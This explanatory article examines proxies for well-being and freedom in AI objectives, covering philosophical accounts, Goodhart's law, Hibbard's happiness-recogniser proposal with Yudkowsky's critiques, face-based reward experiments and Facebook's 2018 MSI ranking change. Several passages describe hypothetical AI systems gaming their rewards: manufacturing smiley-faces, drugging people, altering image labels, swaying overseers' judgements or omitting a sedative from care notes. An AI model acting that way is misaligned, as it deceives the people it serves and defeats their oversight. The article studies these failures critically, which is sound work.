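# Making AI objectives track human well-being and freedom through proxy measures

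## What well-being, freedom and proxy measures are

In artificial intelligence (AI), a proxy is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of a target, which is something they care about but cannot measure directly. Some researchers have proposed AI systems whose goals or limits depend on whether people are well and free, and some companies have deployed roughly similar systems. No instrument measures well-being or freedom directly, so each system needs a proxy, such as smiles in a photograph, comments under a post, ratings of a chatbot's answer, survey scores, or the number of outcomes a person can bring about. An AI system conditions on a proxy when its goal, limits or choice of action depend on the proxy's value.

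Proxies are also common outside AI. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well being* explains that quality-adjusted life years measure roughly how healthy a person is, and that people often use them as an indicator of welfare. But a healthy person can still be lonely or bored. This gap between a proxy and what it stands for does limited damage when someone with judgement interprets the number before making a decision. It matters more when a machine searches for whatever raises the number. The size of the gap depends on what well-being and freedom are, and philosophers disagree about both.

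### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, valued an experience by its duration and intensity, so on his version a life has something like a score. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences they most valued, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their life, without their knowing they were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things as well as experience doing them. Hedonists reply that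 people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so a hedonist may also recommend being attached to real activities.

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The novelist in the machine wanted to write a novel and has not written one, so that desire is unmet. The theory is popular partly because economists found desires easier to measure than pleasure. Choices are visible and money offers a common scale, whereas pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare between them.

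The first difficulty for desire theory is Derek Parfit's example of an addict. A drug gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and the supply is free and endless. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, taking up the drug improves a life. A machine that maximised satisfied desires could likewise raise its total by creating cravings that were easy to satisfy. Desire theorists respond first by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and then by giving priority to the desires a person would have if fully informed. The second response addresses the case of an orphan raised by monks from infancy, who chooses to stay in the monastery because he has no idea what life as a cook or a gardener would be like.

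Objective list theorists hold that some things, perhaps knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics find this elitist. One compromise is that the things on the list are good for a person only if the person also enjoys or wants them.

The three accounts imply different judgments of a life John Rawls described. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. A theorist of informed desire has to say that her life is going well. Someone whose list includes friendship and knowledge will think she is wasting her life, and a hedonist will ask whether she enjoys the counting. An AI assistant instructed to promote her well-being might help her count under one account and try to talk her out of it under another.

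### Satisfied preferences as a stand-in for well-being

Alignment, the project of making AI systems act reliably in line with people's values, has mostly followed the economists. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they would choose, and training pushes the system towards outputs the reward model scores highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the general outlook "preferentist" and rejects it.

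The critics argue that getting what one prefers does not always make one better off. People may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding, as *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) adds that conversational ratings capture immediate satisfaction rather than longer-term welfare. Preferences can also rest on false information or shrink to fit poor circumstances, two objections that Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, takes from the debate in economics. Philosophers call preferences that have shrunk in this way adaptive preferences. An AI system may itself cause this shrinking, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that measuring whether preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want. *Position* (2026) makes the most sweeping objection,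 claiming that even coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, and proposes holding AI to minimum standards such as accuracy and honesty instead.

Preferences are still some evidence of what people care about, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves treat them that way. They also accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people can easily say how they weigh time against comfort.

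### Four accounts of freedom

One account, long the standard one, equates freedom with the absence of interference. Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty in a 1958 essay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), most defenders of this account count an obstacle as interference only if other people create it. On their view, a woman is unfree to leave her house if a neighbour locks her in, but merely unable to leave if a snowdrift blocks her door.

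A different approach measures freedom by how many options a person has and how much they differ. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms must rank sets of options by the number of options in each. They called this principle naive. It implies that a choice among four brands of toothpaste offers more freedom than a choice among three careers. Theorists have tried to account for variety or to weight options by importance. But if the weights depend on how valuable each option is, it is unclear what "freedom" adds to the claim that people should have valuable options.

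The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen understands freedom as capability, a real opportunity to do or be something one has reason to value. On this view, a snowdrift can limit a person's freedom as much as a neighbour's interference can, and so can illness and poverty.

Republican theorists (the name is unrelated to any party) define freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power. Philip Pettit requires that nobody else be able to interfere arbitrarily in a person's affairs. Power is arbitrary when it is not controlled, either by effective and commonly known rules or by the people who live under it, depending on the theorist.

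A standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* shows how these accounts of freedom differ. A well-meaning master has the legal right to treat his slaves as he pleases, but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, they have a good measure of it. A count of the things they can do on an ordinary day may also be high. A capability theorist would also ask, for instance, whether they can get an education or leave for good. A republican would call them unfree because the master could change his mind tomorrow. Measuring freedom by interference also has the odd result that a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stays on his good side becomes freer each year, because he suffers less interference. An AI system that ran most of a person's affairs and seldom interfered would be in roughly the same position as this master.

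Defenders of negative liberty answer that they count combinations of actions and the probability of future interference, so a person who can reach her goals only by grovelling already scores lower. Republicans reply that it is not enough for interference to be improbable, and that others must be unable to interfere with impunity. That demand is hard to meet in full, since some coalition of neighbours could always overpower anyone, and the dispute is still open. The republican account also has difficulty with a community where known and properly controlled rules regulate life in minute detail, because people there have little choice even though nobody is under arbitrary power.

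Freedom is also distinct from happiness. Theorists of negative freedom ask whether anyone would stop a person from doing whatever they might want to do, not just what they want now. If only current wants counted, a perfectly contented slave would be perfectly free, and people could free themselves by wanting less. This makes freedom harder to measure, because it depends on whether others would stop the person from doing things they never try.

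### Goodhart's law

Suppose a call centre notices that its best staff finish their calls quickly, and starts paying everyone more for shorter calls. This may work at first, because people drop the small talk and look things up faster. Then someone realises they can shorten calls even more by hanging up on customers. The average call keeps getting shorter, but customers get angrier.

This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy. A statistical regularity, in his words as *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives them, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's generalisation, as *Why machines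 will still not rule the world* (2026) notes. ("Target" in her sentence means the number that people aim at, which is the proxy in the vocabulary used here.)

Let M be the proxy and V the target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that even if M and V rise and fall together in past data, the policy with the highest expected M may not be the one with the highest expected V. The data describe what people did before anyone was trying to raise M, when they weren't hanging up on customers, for example. A proxy therefore needs to be validated under the optimization pressure it will face in use.

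Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches for ways to raise its score. More pressure does not always make outcomes worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates its effect to the discrepancy between proxy and target, especially how often that discrepancy is extreme. Where extreme discrepancies are rare, high scores still mostly pick out good outcomes. As they become more common relative to extreme successes, more of the highest scores are due to errors in the proxy. Further optimisation then either stops improving the target (the weak case) or makes it worse (the strong case). A formal model gives a related result for measures that omit something people value.

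### Four uses of a proxy

How much optimization pressure a proxy is under depends on what designers use it for. For example, an AI system might draw up a care home's timetable, and the residents might report their mood each week as a score out of ten.

The system might maximise the score, which means looking for the timetable with the highest score without stopping at any particular number. It could raise the score by any means, including holding the survey straight after pudding.

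The score might instead serve as a floor. For example, the system could minimise costs on condition that the average mood never falls below six. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention this approach, in which some values stay within a range while the system maximises others. The system then gets no reward for raising mood from eight to nine, which removes much of the pressure on the score. Some pressure remains at the boundary, because the cost target favours the cheapest way to reach six, which may produce a misleading score. A floor also gives the system no reason to exceed it. *Positive Alignment* makes the same complaint about safety rules, which set out what a model must not do and leave excellence undefined.

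A proxy, such as a mood score, can also be used during training as a reward signal, the number that training teaches a model to increase. The finished system may never receive a mood score again, but it keeps the habits that raised the score in training. These can include habits that raised the score without improving well-being.

Finally, the developers might train the system on something else and use the mood score only as a test before release. Because the training hasn't optimised for the score, a good result is better evidence than it would be in the other three roles. A developer can easily lose this advantage by building forty versions and releasing the one with the best result, because that selection also optimises for the score. *Why machines will still not rule the world* describes the same problem in AI benchmarks, where selective reporting and training on data that contains the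 test items weaken the link between the score and the ability it is meant to measure.

### Precise enough to discuss, precise enough to optimise

People can discuss a concept usefully if they agree on the clear cases and can argue about the rest. But a system that optimises for the concept needs a value, or at least a ranking, for every outcome it could bring about, including outcomes that nobody has imagined. The system will still do something in cases the definition doesn't cover.

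Philosophical accounts of well-being were not written to be precise enough to program. "Hedonism" sounds like a single quantity, but *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* finds at least four under the name: tranquillity, the balance of pleasure over pain, satisfaction with one's life, and a stable emotional condition. A programmer would have to pick one. Accounts that list several goods raise the question of how to weigh one against another. T. M. Scanlon doubted that any theory would ever say how success in one's aims compares with personal relations, because too much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people do weigh such things, for instance when a well-paid job would take them far from their friends. Both points seem right, since a person can make the comparison when it comes up without being able to write down in advance the rule that a machine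 would need.

A definition of freedom also needs rules for telling one option from another, deciding how much each counts, and comparing a locked door with a fine or a threat. We can make a measure exact by stipulating these rules. Empowerment, which measures in bits how much an agent's actions can influence later events, is exact in this way, and so is a simple count of options. But an exact measure can still measure the wrong thing. For example, counting options ranks a larger choice of toothpastes above a smaller choice of careers.

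## Happiness read from faces and voices

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed making human happiness the basic value of intelligent machines, with people's faces, voices and body language as the proxy. He expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about a century. He doubted that rules would keep these machines safe, because rules are ambiguous and a superintelligence could search them for loopholes. Any learning system needs something to reinforce some behaviour and discourage the rest, and Hibbard wanted to use human happiness for this.

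### The two steps

Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's expressions, voices and posture. They would then build the recogniser permanently into much more capable machines, as the source of their reward signal. When people looked and sounded happy, these more capable machines would become more likely to repeat what they had been doing, and when people looked unhappy, less likely.

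Hibbard wanted machines to value people's future happiness rather than their immediate smiles. Investors already used learning machines to predict share prices, and he thought machines could similarly learn to predict happiness and treat the predictions as values. He suggested adding predicted health and wealth, but warned against reducing everything to one number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and attends to whichever one needs it, though he gave no formula for this.

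### Mannequins, drugs and unintended concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), criticized the proposal on several grounds, first on a mailing list in 2003 and later in a book chapter and an essay.

One objection is that a powerful machine could manufacture the signs of happiness. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the machine would satisfy its recogniser with quintillions of tiny mannequins. In Yudkowsky's later chapter, the mannequins became molecular smiley-faces covering the galaxy. A weak machine can only get smiles by pleasing people, so it would seem to work well until it could make substitutes, and we would learn little from years of good behaviour. In *Magical Categories*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that if the recogniser accepted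 only real human faces, the machine would wire a person's face into a permanent smile and start making copies.

Drugs are a different problem, because the people are real and may feel wonderful. Yudkowsky called his imaginary drug "euphoride". Another member of the list, Robin Lee Powell, suggested in 2006 that a machine might find the brain's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. In both cases the recogniser could be accurate about how people feel. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what well-being is. A simple hedonist has trouble objecting, as with Nozick's experience machine, but a desire theorist or an objective list theorist can say that these people have lost most of what made their lives good.

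Yudkowsky's third objection is that the training examples don't determine which concept the machine learns. Suppose engineers show it three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. "Smiling human" and "smile-shaped object" both fit every label, but only the second covers the molecular smiley-face that the machine encounters years later.

More examples help less than one might expect. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible images. A concept sorts each image into yes or no, so the number of possible concepts is 2 to the power of the number of possible images. Each new labelled image eliminates half of the remaining concepts, and no feasible number of images would leave just one. What a machine learns therefore depends heavily on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise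 in some ways rather than others.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about the US Army that he could never trace and that may not be true. Researchers trained a network on 100 photographs to spot camouflaged tanks, and it classified another 100 correctly. The Pentagon then found that the network did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

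*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) discusses a controversial attempt by Wu and Zhang to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Critics suggested that the non-criminals in the data were smiling and the criminals were frowning, so the classifier may only have learned to tell smiles from frowns.

The company Aligned AI turned the problem into a benchmark called HappyFaces. In its labelled photographs, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". A classifier trained on these could learn to rely on either the face or the word, and Aligned AI expects a typical network to use the word because it is more prominent. An algorithm must learn both ways of classifying the photographs with the help of unlabelled ones, some of which pair a smile with "SAD" or a straight face with "HAPPY". A person can then say which way they meant. When 10% of the unlabelled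 photographs were mismatched, Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5%, while mostly random behaviour can score 75%.

This is real progress on the third objection, but the method depends on having pictures that fit one concept but not the other. Nobody training a happiness recogniser would have pictures of galaxies full of molecular smiley-faces, or know to look for them.

### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard's best-known reply is that Yudkowsky underestimated the machine's recogniser. In *Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures of faces would not fool it. He also complained that Yudkowsky blamed him for the failings of the army's neural network when he had never proposed using one like it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining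 a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a person.

A better recogniser would deal with the crudest mannequins, but it would not help with drugs, because a drugged person has a real human smile. It is also an incomplete answer to the problem of many concepts. Any competent machine can tell a smiley-face from a human face, but it still has to decide whether to count the smiley-face as a smile. The right answer depends on why we are asking. Yudkowsky points out that someone sorting artworks would readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

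High accuracy on ordinary faces may not be enough. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that the calculation engineers use to improve an image classifier can also show how to make the classifier get an image wrong through changes too small for people to notice. A recogniser can therefore do very well on ordinary faces and badly on images found by searching for its mistakes. A machine rewarded for high scores would be doing that kind of search, although it would have to move physical objects rather than edit pixels, which is harder.

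Hibbard gave a different answer on drugs, arguing in 2003 that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour. The model would associate happiness with things like a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and addiction. A baby first values its mother for warmth and milk, and these simple values grow into a much richer attachment. Hibbard said he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

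Hibbard made this more specific in a second message under *Two draft papers* (2006), saying the machine should respond to expressions of long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. He argued that people do not regard someone whose pleasure centres are permanently on as satisfied with life in this sense, and that the machine would make the same judgement.

This is a good answer to the drug objection, but it changes what the machine has to measure. Besides pleasure, the machine must now judge whether someone is active, loved and doing worthwhile work, much as an objective list theorist would. A face shows very little of this. Hibbard accepted that people express their emotions through the whole way they live, including what they say, so the recogniser would have to assess entire lives. This makes the problem of many concepts worse, because "a satisfying life" can be misunderstood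 in far more ways than "a smile".

Hibbard's third reply was that his critics were attacking a version he had replaced. In a 2004 paper he proposed two sets of learning processes that run at the same time. The first set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and its learning is reinforced when the humans it currently recognises agree with the results. The second set learns how to behave, and its reward is human happiness under the first set's current definition. People keep correcting that definition as the world changes.

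This reply does more than the other two to address the problem of many concepts. Yudkowsky notes that pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could never teach a machine whether switching off life support is murder, because the ancient Greeks had no life support. Under Hibbard's later design, people could settle such a question when it came up, but they would need to notice it before the machine had acted on its own answer many times.

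In the later design, people's agreement determines what counts as happiness, so a machine could also raise its reward by influencing what people say instead of making them happier. The definition is also circular, because the humans the system already recognises help decide what it will recognise as human. In Yudkowsky's version of this objection, the machine would mass-produce things resembling programmers, which would say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

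Hibbard also listed conditions for a fair test of his idea. The machine would count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it gained nothing by killing the miserable. It would combine people's happiness in a way that did not reward it merely for adding or removing people, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. These rules fix the problems they were written for but can cause others. For example, if death counts as the worst possible state, the machine has a reason to keep a dying patient alive through any amount of pain, even against the patient's wishes.

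He made one more point that seems right. Yudkowsky's argument works against any value that designers tie to something measurable, not just against smiles. SIAI's own guidelines avoided the problem by leaving their central goal without such a definition, and Hibbard objected that this let designers interpret the goal however they liked. So someone who rejects his recogniser still needs a better idea. (Jacob Cannell, for one, claims that rewarding a machine for people's empowerment would avoid these failures.)

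### Understanding happiness and being rewarded for it

A machine can understand what happiness is without being rewarded for producing it, so the charge of contradiction fails. In Hibbard's 2001 design, engineers fix the happiness recogniser in advance, while the machine's model of the world keeps improving. The model might eventually include everything a wise person knows about happiness. It would also include the fact that wired-up faces get a high score from the recogniser, and that score reinforces the machine's behaviour.

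People are often in this position. A salesman on commission may know exactly which customers will regret buying a timeshare. He is paid for each sale, so knowing this doesn't stop him from selling to them, and it may help him find customers who won't read the contract.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the AI safety researcher describes a simple case in which an AI gets its reward from images labelled "happy" and then gains the ability to change the text on the images. It could then collect the reward without making any face happier, however well it could read faces.

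Hibbard's example of the baby suggests a possible solution, because a system rewarded for something may not end up pursuing the reward itself. A machine that always earned its smiles by being kind might come to value kindness, or people's happiness, and then have no reason to use mannequins. But the training gives no particular reason to expect this. Pleasing people, producing smiles and raising the recogniser's score all earned the same reward, so the problem of many concepts applies to the machine's goals as well as to its recogniser. Hibbard's machine would also keep learning from its reward after its release, so if it ever tried a shortcut that scored better than kindness, its training would reinforce the shortcut.

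### Facial reactions as a training signal

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) tried one modest version of the idea in *Learning via social awareness*, using people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a model that draws simple pictures of things like cats and crabs.

In a pilot study, seven people rated 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. Ratings rose with contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and fell with concentration and sadness. The researchers then recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches and compared each person's expressions with their own average, because some people look gloomier than others.

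Sketch RNN makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers. One network learned to predict viewers' expressions from these numbers, and a second learned to adjust the numbers so that the predicted expressions showed more amusement and contentment and less sadness and concentration. Sketch RNN itself stayed the same.

Two double-blind tests compared the new drawings with the originals. In the first, with 76 viewers and 536 sketches, all four expressions changed in the intended direction, but only the changes in amusement and sadness were statistically significant. In the second, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches. They preferred the new ones 2,843 times and the old ones 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%. The second test is more convincing because the training had not used people's choices.

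The experiment also shows that facial expressions are a noisy measure. People smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures and at their own faces on the webcam, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. Jaques and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to smile when they were frustrated. Viewers also looked sadder as they saw more sketches, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session.

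After training, the model drew cats with larger, smiling faces, having learned that smiling cats make people smile. This is harmless, and people did like the drawings. But Jaques and colleagues also claimed that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against human interests. Their experiment doesn't test this, because a system that can only draw has to get smiles by drawing better cats and has no way to drug its audience.

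Other researchers have used facial expressions to train robots and software agents. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes a robot that summarised scientific documents one sentence at a time. Software classified the user's expression as dislike, neutral or like, which counted as −1, 0 or 1 towards the reward.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used facial reactions as evidence of how well a task was going. They recorded people watching an agent perform a task badly, and trained a network to infer from the reactions how good or bad each event was. The network could rank events in the task, improve the agent's behaviour from live reactions, and evaluate a robot arm's movements on a different task. This seems safer than making the facial expressions themselves the goal, although a system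 optimised strongly enough could still learn to provoke whatever expressions the network scores as success.

### What language models change

Today's language models can explain why a ward full of sedated, smiling patients is not a happy place. They have learned from a great deal of human writing, including many discussions of unusual cases, so they probably apply the word "happiness" to new cases much more as people do than a network trained on photographs of smiles would. This weakens Yudkowsky's third objection considerably. It weakens the other two much less, because a system that can explain what is wrong with the ward may still be rewarded for something else.

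Designers could try to close this gap by making a model's judgement of happiness the reward. *RLVER* (2025) partly does this with a simulated user, which talks to the language model in training and has an emotion score from 0 to 100 that changes after each reply. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the conversation. Its designers call these rewards "verifiable", and chose them because large-scale training tends to exploit the flaws in learned reward models. They also consider the scores easier to interpret, but there is no real person whose feelings could be checked against them. Training could still produce replies that raise the simulated user's score but would irritate a real person.

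Even an excellent judge's ratings depend on the information it receives. "Calm, comfortable and has made no complaints" could describe a care home resident who is contented or one who is heavily sedated. If the system being rewarded also writes the notes, it can raise its score by not mentioning the sedative.

Another option is to give a system information about people's faces without rewarding it for changing them. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (Feng, Fleig and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model tutors that received facial cues in their prompts, without retraining. Some tutors received a written description of the student's facial movements, and others received the video frame with the strongest expression. The descriptions made replies more responsive to the student's expression with every language model tested, and the selected frame worked better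 than a random one. Because the tutors aren't rewarded when a student smiles, they have much less incentive to elicit smiles artificially. However, the students were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether real students would feel better.

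## Facebook's 2018 change to meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, the personalised list that billions of people saw when they opened the site. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he wanted people to interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively watching videos, because research suggested this was better for their well-being. Facebook's proxy for well-being was "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted count of comments, reactions, reshares and similar responses.

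Most of the details come from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. They show that Facebook also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017 and the company feared people might eventually stop using the site.

### From well-being research to a points system

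Shortly before the change, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) set out evidence in *Hard Questions* that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. Passive scrolling may make people feel worse, while exchanging messages and comments with people they care about can be good for them. Among the findings described in Fortune's *Facebook admits social media can harm your mental health* (2017), people who clicked more likes and links reported worse mental health, while messages and comments between close friends were associated with less depression and loneliness. The important interactions were one-to-one exchanges, not status updates.

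Associations like these don't establish that commenting makes anyone happier. People with close friends have more people to write to, and the friendships alone may make them happier. *Mindsets Matter*, by Ernala, Burke and colleagues, describes the related findings on time spent and well-being as unresolved.

Zuckerberg nevertheless made meaningful interactions the goal for his product teams. This assumed that interactions prompted by a ranking algorithm would do people as much good as those they sought out themselves, and that people cared about their Facebook friends. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a May 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had weakened the link between adding people as friends and caring about them. Adding a friend had almost no downside, because the algorithm would hide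 the posts of anyone the user found boring.

Staff then had just over a month to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The survey was evidence of what people find meaningful, but not of what improves their lives. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society noted that the internal document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

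Staff also analysed experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of response helped with the company's commercial problem of keeping people posting. Clicking "like" added a point, although one of the earlier studies had linked it to worse mental health.

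In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people involved were members of the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

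The table compares two invented posts. In the first, a woman tells her friends that her father is home from hospital. Eighty friends like the post, ten others react with a heart, and four write something like "So happy for you all". In the second, someone complains about parking outside a school, and twenty strangers each leave an angry reaction and two comments insulting one another. The table assumes that every comment counts and that friends' responses count in full.

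| Response | Points each | Father home from hospital | Parking argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 80 × 1 = 80 | 0 |
| Reaction emojis | 5 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 × 30 = 120 | 40 × 30 = 1,200 |
| Multiplier | | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | | 250 | 390 |

The argument scores higher, even though it involves 20 people instead of 94 and loses 70% of its points because those people are strangers. The real News Feed was more complicated, since it predicted each user's responses and used many other signals. But the weights did not distinguish a kind comment from an insult, and people tend to write more comments when they argue.

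### Why the old correlation could fail

The link between comments and well-being could weaken, as Goodhart's law predicts, even if nobody tried to exploit the algorithm. Suppose that before 2018 comments made people happier because most were friendly and came from friends. Once the algorithm favours posts that attract comments, more people see arguments and join in, and the average comment becomes less friendly.

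Publishers and political parties also respond to the change by writing more of the kinds of posts that do well, including posts designed to start arguments.

### What Facebook's researchers found

In the summer of 2018, months after the change, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed.

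Peretti had a reason to blame the algorithm, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But an internal Facebook memo in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The memo's author looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and concluded that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed. Other researchers at the company found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

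Political parties complained too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative, and Spanish parties said that harsh attacks got the most engagement. These parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own behaviour, although researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but this is weaker evidence because the rise followed violent clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which could explain it.

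The change had some benefits. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, the fall in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose. MSI therefore did more to counter falling engagement than to make the feed healthier.

### What the company changed and how it replied

One part of the algorithm, called "downstream MSI", promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. After tests showed that reducing this boost also reduced false content, Facebook reduced it for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had presented MSI as a way to improve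 well-being, but a material fall in MSI would now be a reason to reject a change meant to reduce false content.

Facebook also reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction, first to 1.5 points and then, in a change planned for October 2020, to zero. Staff asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. In the invented example, a weight of zero lowers the parking argument's score only from 390 to 360, so it still wins. The actual change seems to have helped more than in the example, since Nieman Lab (2021) reports that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content while their activity stayed the same. Still, the emoji probably received too much of the blame. The Cato Institute points out that every new reaction had the same weight, and that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry".

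A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the algorithm already took likes, comments and shares into account, and that the company had tested the new scale three times before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce the damage. Andy Stone, another spokesperson, replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Stone's answer is reasonable if the charge is that Facebook caused political division in general, but the company's own researchers had made the narrower claim that its algorithm rewarded outrage.

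The company has since relied more on asking people directly. Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) describes surveys, introduced in 2019, that ask users whether a post was worth their time. The company, now called Meta, uses the answers to predict which other posts people will find worthwhile. The idea predates MSI. Zhang and Chen had already written in Facebook's *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016) that likes, clicks and comments don't always reveal what is most meaningful to people.

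### Stray's case for better metrics

Jonathan Stray, who studies recommendation algorithms, argues in Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* that companies should respond to failures like this with better metrics and check them repeatedly. Large systems already optimise for something, he says, so if companies don't measure well-being, their systems will be left optimising for engagement or profit.

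Stray would start with an established measure of well-being, such as the survey question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", and involve the people affected in choosing it. The company would then find a proxy it can estimate for each possible output, judge the product team by that proxy, and perhaps build it into the algorithm. It would also keep checking whether both measures were still suitable. Stray accepts that optimising only for survey answers would probably fail. He also expects any metric to eventually stop being useful, because people learn to game it.

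On this view, Facebook's main mistake was to leave out the last step, which was to evaluate whether the change had improved anyone's well-being. Stray, working from public statements, found no published evaluation of this, even though the link between MSI and well-being was only inferred from earlier research.

The internal documents support Stray on this point but show a problem with his remedy, which depends on the people who run a system being free to change its objective. Facebook's staff checked what users thought of their feeds and found problems within months, but the company took about two years to make some of the repairs and resisted others that might reduce engagement. Better measurement would not have been enough unless someone with the authority to change the algorithm was willing to accept a lower MSI score.

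### Experiments with other rankings

Researchers outside the companies have since tested ranking posts by something other than engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet.

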